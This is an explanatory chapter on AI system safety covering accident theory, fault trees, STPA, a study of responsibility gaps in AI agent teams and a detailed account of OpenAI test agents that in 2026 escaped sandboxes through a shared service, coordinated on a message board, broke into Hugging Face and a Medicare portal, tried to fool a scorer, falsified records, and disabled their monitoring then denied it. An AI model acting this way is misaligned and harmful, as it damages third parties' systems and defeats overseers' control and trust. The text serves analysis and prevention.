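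Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept much of this diagnosis but call the conclusion too pessimistic. They point out that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which means backup parts and extra checks. Engineers can also remove a dangerous material, simplify a design or put more slack between its parts. They don't have to foresee every cause of an accident either. For example, they can put lifeboats on a ship without listing all the ways it might sink. Perrow's theory is also hard to test because it gives no accident rate, so a long safe record doesn't refute it.

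Machine learning makes a system more complex, because nobody can list the rules a model has learned. The user largely decides how tightly to couple the model to everything else. A hospital has time to find a mistake if its model summarises notes for a clerk, but not if the model sends orders straight to a dispensing machine.

### Organisations with few accidents

Other researchers studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. Their cases included two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grid operators and firefighting teams. They attributed the low number of accidents to four features: leaders who gave safety the same priority as performance, a culture that combined central rules with local authority, close study of accidents and near misses, and plenty of redundancy. The second feature responded to Perrow.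 Even a junior sailor can halt a landing on a carrier, so an organisation can apparently train staff in strict procedures and still let them act on what they see.

Dulac and colleagues reply that these organisations did not run the kind of system Perrow had in mind. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, restricts how aircraft pass between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. By the researchers' own description, the staff also knew almost everything technical about their work. NASA's Space Shuttle, by contrast, had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it or remove its protection against destruction, and at any time more than 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly with unresolved problems.

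AI developers are closer to the Shuttle's engineers than to air traffic controllers, because they understand their models poorly and change them often. They can still study near misses, as air traffic controllers do. But much of air traffic control's safety comes from the slack in its design, and a company that copied only the culture would not gain that slack.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices, already down about 4 per cent that day, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

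The cascade began in the market for E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. an investment manager started a program to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target sales equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the first contracts. They don't hold large positions for long, and at about 2:41 they began to sell. This raised the trading volume, so the manager's program sold faster. In a hypothetical example, if volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the program would raise its sales from 900 a minute to 3,600, even if no new buyer had arrived.

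By 2:44 the futures had fallen about 3 per cent. The fall spread to shares because other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares to profit from the difference, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. In a stretch of about 15 seconds after 2:45, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, 49 per cent of the total, but increased their own holdings by only about 200 because they were passing the same contracts to one another.

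At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Their price steadied and then rose. But many firms' programs had stopped trading individual shares because price moves had exceeded the firms' safety limits. With few real buyers or sellers left, some orders were matched with placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and shares sold for as little as a cent or as much as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

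CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, disputed the emphasis on one seller, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was selling. But volume is a poor measure of how much selling a market can absorb, since the 27,000 trades took only 200 contracts off the market. The manager's program had the same flaw, because it treated high volume as a sign of many willing buyers.

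Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found from transaction records that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. CME Group reported that its controls had worked as designed. The crash therefore fits Perrow's theory well, since parts that each behaved as usual combined to produce an accident.

The programs in the official account followed trading rules that people had written and did not use machine learning, but the crash is still a useful model for automated systems that respond to one another faster than people can. A learned rule can rely on a bad proxy as easily as a written one, and its owner will have more trouble finding the flaw. The five-second pause also applies to other systems, because it put slack into a tightly coupled market. Cancelling trades is not a remedy that a hospital or a power grid can copy, since the harm there may be physical.

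### Checks that fail together

Engineers often guard against errors by adding a second check. Suppose that each of two checkers misses one dangerous error in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss the same error in

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

of cases, or one in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's failures come from a cause they share, such as a faulty sensor that both rely on. This is a common-cause failure. The shared cause defeats both checkers in one case in 1,000, and separate failures coincide in a few more:

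$$0.1 \times 0.01 + (0.9 \times 0.01)^2 \approx 0.0011$$

The pair fails about eleven times as often as a calculation that assumes independent failures suggests. A third checker with the same weakness would hardly help. The three would almost never fail together by chance, but the shared cause would still make them all fail in one case in 1,000. Adding a checker that doesn't depend on the sensor would help far more.

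Different language models often make the same mistakes, so a company that uses models from several developers may not get independent checks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced agreement a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance.

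A company that compares two models' answers and investigates only disagreements would miss 60 per cent of the questions that both got wrong in the first collection. Models from the same developer gave the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures, which suggests that better models may be less useful for checking one another.

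However, two people who were both wrong would probably also agree more often than the one-third expected by chance, because some wrong answers are tempting. The 60 per cent figure also covers only questions that both models got wrong. It isn't the share of failures with a common cause, so it doesn't belong in the formula above.

The same problem affects tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

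They also simulated 20 employers who each rank the same applicants for the same job and interview the top quarter. If every employer ranked at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these repeated rejections are legitimate, since 20 good recruiters would also all reject a hopeless application. But if the models misjudge an applicant for a shared reason, applying to another employer won't correct the error.

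### A fault tree for a power grid

Safety engineers use a fault tree to work out how failures combine. They start from an event they want to prevent and trace it back to its possible causes. At each branching point, either all the causes below it must occur (AND) or any one is enough (OR).

The example here is an invented AI that balances load on a power grid. Every five minutes it orders power stations and batteries to supply more or less electricity, and if supply runs short it can disconnect a district. A grid is tightly coupled, because supply has to match demand at every moment. If demand gets too far ahead, generators may disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the shortage worse. A software check and a human operator review each order before it takes effect. The probabilities are also invented:

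- A dangerous order takes effect (AND)
  - The AI issues a dangerous order (OR)
    - It receives a faulty sensor reading: 1 order in 1,000
    - It forecasts demand badly: 4 orders in 1,000
  - The software check misses the error: 1 in 100
  - The operator misses the error: 1 in 10

For rare events, engineers can add the probabilities at an OR and, if the causes are independent, multiply them at an AND:

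$$(0.001 + 0.004) \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.000005$$

With 288 orders a day, a dangerous one would take effect about once in two years.

Suppose, however, that the software check reads the same sensor as the AI. It then misses every error that comes from a faulty reading, and only the operator is left to catch those errors:

$$0.001 \times 0.1 + 0.004 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 \approx 0.0001$$

A dangerous order now takes effect about once a month, even though each part is exactly as reliable as before. The tree would not have shown the problem if nobody had asked where the check got its data.

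Fault trees also work badly for accidents in which nothing breaks. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its sensors produced a false signal when the landing legs unfolded. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The software met its written requirements, but they didn't mention the false signals, which the sensors were known to produce.

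### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a four-step method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), that also covers accidents of this kind. STPA treats safety as a problem of control, so its users look for harmful commands whether or not a part has failed.

Analysts first list the losses that people want to avoid. For the grid AI, these include deaths, damaged equipment and long power cuts. The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to those losses, such as demand exceeding supply by more than the grid can tolerate, or a line carrying more current than it safely can. They reverse each hazard to get a design rule, such as "no line may carry more than its safe current".

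The analysts model the control structure by drawing a diagram of who or what controls what. The AI sends commands to power stations, batteries and switches, and sensors send readings back. Operators set the AI's limits and can turn it off, and they rely on a screen that displays its plans. Managers set the operators' staffing and targets, so the diagram includes them too. Every controller has a process model, which represents the thing it controls. Thomas (2013) notes that accidents often occur when that model is wrong.

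**Find the unsafe control actions.** For every command in the diagram, the analysts ask four questions. For the AI's order to disconnect a district, the answers might be:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | Demand outruns supply and the AI disconnects nobody |
| The controller gives it when it causes a hazard | The AI disconnects a district whose hospital has no working backup generator |
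| The timing or order is wrong | The AI waits until generators have begun to shut down |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The AI reconnects the district before supply has recovered |

The analysts then work out the causal scenarios by asking why each of these might happen. The AI might wait too long because its readings arrive two minutes late and show a grid that still has enough power. Its training data may contain no heatwave as severe as the present one. An operator, under orders to reduce power cuts, may have raised the threshold at which the AI acts. Or the AI may rely on electricity from a neighbouring grid whose own AI relies on imports from this one. In that case, both systems could work as designed and still black out two regions.

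Each scenario leads to a requirement. If readings can arrive late, they need time stamps, and the AI needs a rule for handling old ones. The scenario with the neighbouring grid requires an agreement between two companies, and neither would discover this need by testing its own model.

### STPA applied to frontier AI

In 2025 the leading AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to identify hazards, but described no systematic method. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tried one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, on a published scenario in which an AI company uses an agent for its own research and worries that the agent will leak secret code.

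Many of the causes Mylius found lay outside the model. Staff might detect a leak but delay the shutdown because an important project is under way, and the security team might lack the authority to overrule them. A human reviewer might let the agent talk them into approving suspicious work. Another cause was an ordinary software bug that leaves the agent's memory intact after a reset, made worse because nothing in the system checks that the reset worked. A company that tested only the model's abilities would probably miss all of these.

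Mylius demonstrated the method on paper, tracing four unsafe control actions to their causes without examining a working company's system. The analysis also began at deployment, so it would not have covered a break-in that started during testing, like the one by OpenAI's agents in 2026. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

Some evidence suggests that the method is worth the effort. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to study the reliability of a service. Fixing the defects they found would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made after the incidents, when it is easier to recognise which defects mattered.

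STPA gives no probabilities, so analysts can't use it to estimate how often a grid will fail. Its results also depend on an accurate diagram, which will soon be out of date if engineers keep giving an agent new tools. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for the last and hardest step, partly because new practitioners get stuck there and partly to help reviewers find gaps. A structured search makes analysts less likely to overlook a cause, but it doesn't guarantee that they have found them all.

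### Teams of AI agents

Responsibility can also get lost between the parts of an organisation, including one made up entirely of AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager, which divided the work, and eight coders, which each wrote part of the program. Every agent in a team ran on the same model. The researchers used five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran most arrangements about 30 times per model.

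In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. These goals were incompatible, because treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even if the program treated only 27 of those 28 and discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445. In the other task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract many views with little misinformation, although the most popular articles were mostly false.

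The researchers measured how far each program favoured safety over the business goal. The table gives the teams' safety scores relative to a single agent with the same model, in percentage points. A negative figure means the team's program missed more sepsis cases or recommended more misinformation than the single agent's.

| Model | Sepsis: ordinary team | Sepsis: with safety lead and document | News: ordinary team | News: with safety lead and document |
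|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | +25 | −3 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −7 | −17 | −1 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | +1 | −12 | −8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | +18 | −14 | −2 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | +6 | −15 | −4 |

To find out why the teams did worse, the researchers had another model check the agents' records for whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results or tried to fix them. Agents in teams did each of these less often. Each coder tended to finish its own part and leave the whole program to others, and some that saw a problem ignored it, explained it away or said that another agent should fix it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency.

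On the sepsis task, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams across the models. The gap shrank to 4 points when the researchers compared runs with the same record of testing, noticing and fixing problems, so these behaviours account for about 84 per cent of the gap. On the news task they account for only 16 per cent, and that result was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains the gap well on the sepsis task but poorly on the news task. Even on the sepsis task the evidence is partly indirect, because the researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed whether agents tested the program.

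Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. The researchers had agents review one another's work, and in some runs they told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. They also tried telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task, but only with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

In the most reliable arrangement, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing the work, and made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, the safety lead restored the testing and fixing that ordinary teams had neglected. The document did not increase testing, but it seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own parts. Results from a third experiment, in which agents wrote consulting proposals and an independent ethics lead replaced the safety lead,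 also supported this combination, most clearly with Opus 4.1.

A program can have a higher safety score without being better overall. One that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis, but at four times the permitted cost. Because the goals conflicted by design, the scores depend more on which goal the agents sacrificed than on how well they could program. The study covers only Claude models, and teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

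The size of the gap was hard to predict even within one model family. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task. A developer who has tested a model as a single agent, or as a team on one task, doesn't know how a team will handle a different task.

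## What went wrong when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Unlike the teams in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, these agents were supposed to work alone, but they found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week after it had ended. Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's 26 August technical report and an outside investigation that the company invited.

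### The test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The instructions forbid getting the flag any other way. OpenAI runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

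Many of the tasks may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be attacked through the intended weakness. Both figures can be right if models attacked some of those programs another way. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, so an agent with an impossible task could keep trying for days.

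About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection. But the agents could install software through an internal service that many sandboxes shared, and that service could reach the internet.

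Safety researchers distinguish between an affordance, which is anything in a system's surroundings that it can use to affect the world, and a permission, which is authorisation to use an affordance. The agents had permission to install software. The service they used for this also let them leave messages for one another and access the internet, two affordances that OpenAI had not authorised.

The agents ran without several of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had left out the filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous hacking because the test was meant to measure what the models could do. The agents also lacked the products' standing instructions to stay within bounds, and no second model reviewed their risky actions.

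OpenAI also did not run the monitors that search an agent's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, although it already used them on most of its internal coding agents, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The filters had to be off for the test to work, but a monitor that only alerts staff would not have lowered any model's score. OpenAI later found that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

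### Ten weeks of warnings

The behaviour began in training, two months before the attack. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the web, but it had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through the shared service and failed, leaving a file behind. A few days later another agent used the service to ask for a missing file, and other agents began to read and answer such notes.

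| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another and, by 26 May, reached the internet | An internal team saw both |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | Staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the intrusion and rebuilt the service |
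| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again by another route | Resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated a new alert |
| 20–21 July | | Found the link to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

OpenAI's staff had three chances to act before the attack. In late May they saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June they traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and saw the agents using the message board there too, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July they removed the agents' access, told the service's developer about the flaw and resumed testing. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Different people in the company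 knew the important facts, but nobody had put them together.

Hugging Face stopped the attack itself by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July. When it announced the break-in three days later, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were safe. The alert on 19 July concerned the separate break-in at OpenAI. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* how OpenAI then learned of its role in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that its investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

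### The damage

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one machine. They copied some internal data and four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the attacker had altered the company's public models or datasets.

The agents also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and they stored material in a user's account at a service that OpenAI has not named. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its products or its customers' data.

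The published accounts mention no injuries, and the harm they describe is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. But the incident resembles two of the causes the law lists: a cyberattack without human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control.

### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at the company over three visits. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They published their report as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

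OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. The rule of three requires failures to be independent, and these were not. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them where hundreds of others could use them.

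OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to steal answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag.

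OpenAI's version of the test did not check the agents' method. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed, so the break-in gained them nothing. They attacked because they were mistaken about how OpenAI scored them, so someone who considered only the actual rewards would not have predicted the attack.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task. One paused for this reason but continued after another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. It treated the post as authorisation, although the other agent had no authority to give it. Some agents refused to take part. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, agents often left a problem for someone else to fix. In this attack, they also adopted one another's goals.

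OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which left out the training runs in May, the break-in at OpenAI after 13 July, and whether the safeguards worked. The researchers did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. They could not question the experimental model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it removed some details of how it had trained that model. The researchers say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

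Even the material within scope was far too long for the three researchers to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7 per cent of the records also contained entries that the agents had falsified while testing ways to deceive the scorer, though all the falsification the researchers found was small and easy to spot. These problems probably affect the findings about the agents' motives more than the count of agents involved.

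### Security, alignment or organisation

Much of OpenAI's technical report treats the incident as a security failure. The sandboxes depended on a shared service with previously unknown flaws, so many agents could escape through the same weak point. OpenAI now plans to put several independent barriers between its agents and the internet. This diagnosis explains how the agents escaped, but not why an agent assigned to complete a spreadsheet tried to escape.

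OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a problem with alignment, and its evidence suggests that its own training contributed. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the system where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward, which made such behaviour more likely in future. Attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common during one of the training runs used to produce the experimental model. That model was also in training while the message board was in use.

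Impossible tasks made matters worse. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93 per cent came from the 198 that no model had solved. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that some model had solved. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages between agents. The combination may have been rare, but more than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, and OpenAI had trained the model to persist.

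The third diagnosis is organisational. In a System-Theoretic Process Analysis, the decision of 27 June would count as a failure to give a stop command. OpenAI accepts that it handled early warnings poorly and has changed its rules. In June, staff needed a reason to stop a test. Now, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

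The organisational failure has the strongest evidence, because OpenAI's own dates show that its staff saw the behaviour and let the work continue. OpenAI would probably have prevented this attack if it had stopped the tests on 27 June and not resumed them until someone understood the message board. But stopping the tests would not have changed what the model had learned in training, and a later attack might have come with fewer warnings.

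### The missing product safeguards

OpenAI says customers never had access to agents in this configuration. When it repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. The model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the records OpenAI checked.

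Critics reply that the trouble started before the hacking test. In OODA Loop's *What Happened*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that models in training built a message board and shared ways to cheat, and that OpenAI went on training them on the results. The dates in OpenAI's report support this argument. They suggest that the product safeguards hold back a tendency that training had helped to create, though they don't refute OpenAI's claim about its products.

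A hundredfold reduction may not be enough when thousands of agents can share what they find. If it applied evenly, 700 attackers would become seven, and it took only one agent to find the credentials. The true effect could be larger, since fewer agents would recruit fewer others, or smaller, since OpenAI describes some of these results as preliminary. The safeguards also cannot prevent this behaviour during training and testing, where it appeared, unless developers use them there.

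### When a test becomes a deployment

OpenAI meant this as a test. It expected the agents to stay in their sandboxes and had no plan to release the experimental model. The California broadcaster KQED notes that the company had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, OpenAI "released" an experimental model. In its usual sense, the word "released" is misleading here because no customer could use the model.

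However, the test was a deployment if judged by its effects, because the agents acted on other companies' real systems. A developer who judges a test by its effects may learn too late that it was a deployment, but OpenAI could have known in advance. The software service was live and connected to the internet, so a single failure in it could give the agents access to the outside world, and this had already happened by 26 May.

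A better rule would treat a test as a deployment whenever a single failure could let the agent reach real systems. ExploitGym would have met that condition from the start. The rule would cover many harmless tests too, because agents often need to install software. The extra precautions would slow research, but the delay seems worth accepting for agents whose task is to break into computers.

### The Medicare portal and other cases

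On 18 June, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

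*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) mentions three other government systems that the agent may have compromised. The known harm in Australia was small. But the agent had been given a research task, not a hacking test, so the case supports the critics' view that the behaviour did not depend on instructions to hack.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On 20 October, it described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

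Axios reports that in the weeks after the July attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Wijk and colleagues add that other companies' agents have set up improvised message boards too. These cases make it hard to blame the attack on one faulty model or one badly built sandbox. They don't show how common such behaviour is, because they come mostly from companies that looked for it and chose to publish what they found.

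### California's lawsuit

In August, 15 states wrote to OpenAI to demand an explanation and tell it to stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California sued the company on 16 November. The state's central claims are that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them without proper oversight and could have foreseen the attack, according to Wells (2026) in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. The state also accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

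OpenAI's own report shows that its agents broke into Hugging Face and that its staff had seen earlier warnings. California still has to prove that the company knew how dangerous the models were and that it misled the public. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and says the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, though the two counts may cover different things. The company says it has improved safety since the summer.

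OpenAI's report partly supports the state's claim that the company could have foreseen the attack. In May, agents in training used leaked Hugging Face credentials, though OpenAI has found no link between that activity and the July break-in. The report does not establish that anyone at the company knew about the May activity at the time. Warnings are easier to recognise after an attack, so the state's claim will depend largely on what OpenAI's staff knew when they let the tests continue on 27 June and resumed them on 7 July.

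## What can records of past incidents show?

Counts of AI incidents often differ as widely as California's and OpenAI's, because people define an incident differently and most collections depend on what companies and journalists make public. The records can prove that a kind of failure happens, and sometimes show how, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens.

### How the collections work

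The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a news article or other report of a harm or near harm. Editors review each submission and add it to an existing incident record or open a new one, so one record may have many reports. In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports of 1,366 distinct incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). By 14 May it held 6,173 reports, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, by the database's director (McGregor, 2026). The newest record in mid-November was number 1,828, but record numbers are labels and don't show how many incidents the database holds.

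The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a much larger monitor. Its software groups news articles about the same event, and an AI model writes the reasons for classing an event as an incident. In September 2026 the monitor listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards (events that could lead to harm). Another count that month was about 17,048, possibly because the software had regrouped some articles. One entry was a study of AI agents in simulated environments, which an editor looking for real-world harm might have left out.

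The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of harm and severity, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. All its incidents come from that database, so finding the same trend in both collections is not independent confirmation. In a pilot for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the experts' final ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but that standard is easy to meet when the experts agreed so little.

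Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, built a smaller collection about AI agents. They gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and court records, and merged duplicates, leaving 487 records. Each record must have a source and a supporting quotation. The registry separates actual harm from demonstrations. A coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025, which counts as harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that an email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, which counts as a demonstration because they documented no harm to a customer.

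| How the event became known | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that researchers or vendors disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38 per cent of the records involve actual harm. If researchers disclosed another 100 weaknesses that had hurt nobody, the share would fall to 31 per cent, even though agents would be no safer.

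### One false alarm, several counts

In 2025 an AI weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Armed police came and handcuffed the student. The AIAAIC Repository, a hand-compiled collection of AI incidents and controversies, added the event. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) then coded it for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of incidents involving children.

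They recorded the harm to the student as a loss of rights and freedoms rather than physical harm, because the student had no bodily injury. They recorded the harm to society as an erosion of due process, and the main failure as poor reliability. In their notes, they also blamed the lack of a human check before the armed response, but the totals don't include this because the coding scheme allows only one main failure.

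Whether the alarm counts as an incident at all depends on the definition. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare most of the definitions in this table:

| Definition | Does the false alarm count? |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: an alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Yes |
| OECD: AI leads to injury, a rights violation or another listed harm | Yes, if the police violated the student's rights |
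| Agent Incident Registry: failures of generative or physically autonomous systems | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Only if it fell under EU law and breached duties that protect fundamental rights |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | No, because it did not involve a frontier model |

If a guard had recognised the bag and called off the police, the event would still count as a near harm in the AI Incident Database. It would not be an incident under the OECD's definition or a serious incident under the EU's, since both require actual harm.

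Collections also differ in what they count as one event. Discord's automated moderation wrongly banned more than 8,000 users in July 2026, and the AI Incident Database has one record for all of them. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found two records in the database for 2024, and 12 for 2025, in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. But some of the 2025 records described many users, and the researchers estimated that the 12 records represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

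### Why a count is not a rate

The number of incidents in a collection, $N$, is roughly

$$N = E \times h \times r$$

where $E$ is how much people use AI, $h$ is the number of harmful events per use, and $r$ is the share of those events that enter the collection. Suppose that use triples, each use becomes half as dangerous, and journalists report twice as large a share of the harm. The count then triples, although the technology is twice as safe.

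Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. That is a factor of 2.25 over two years. If use of AI grew by more than that, which seems likely after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, harm per use could have fallen. It could also have risen, if journalists had lost interest and covered a smaller share of incidents. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the counts for past years also keep changing because editors continue to add old events.

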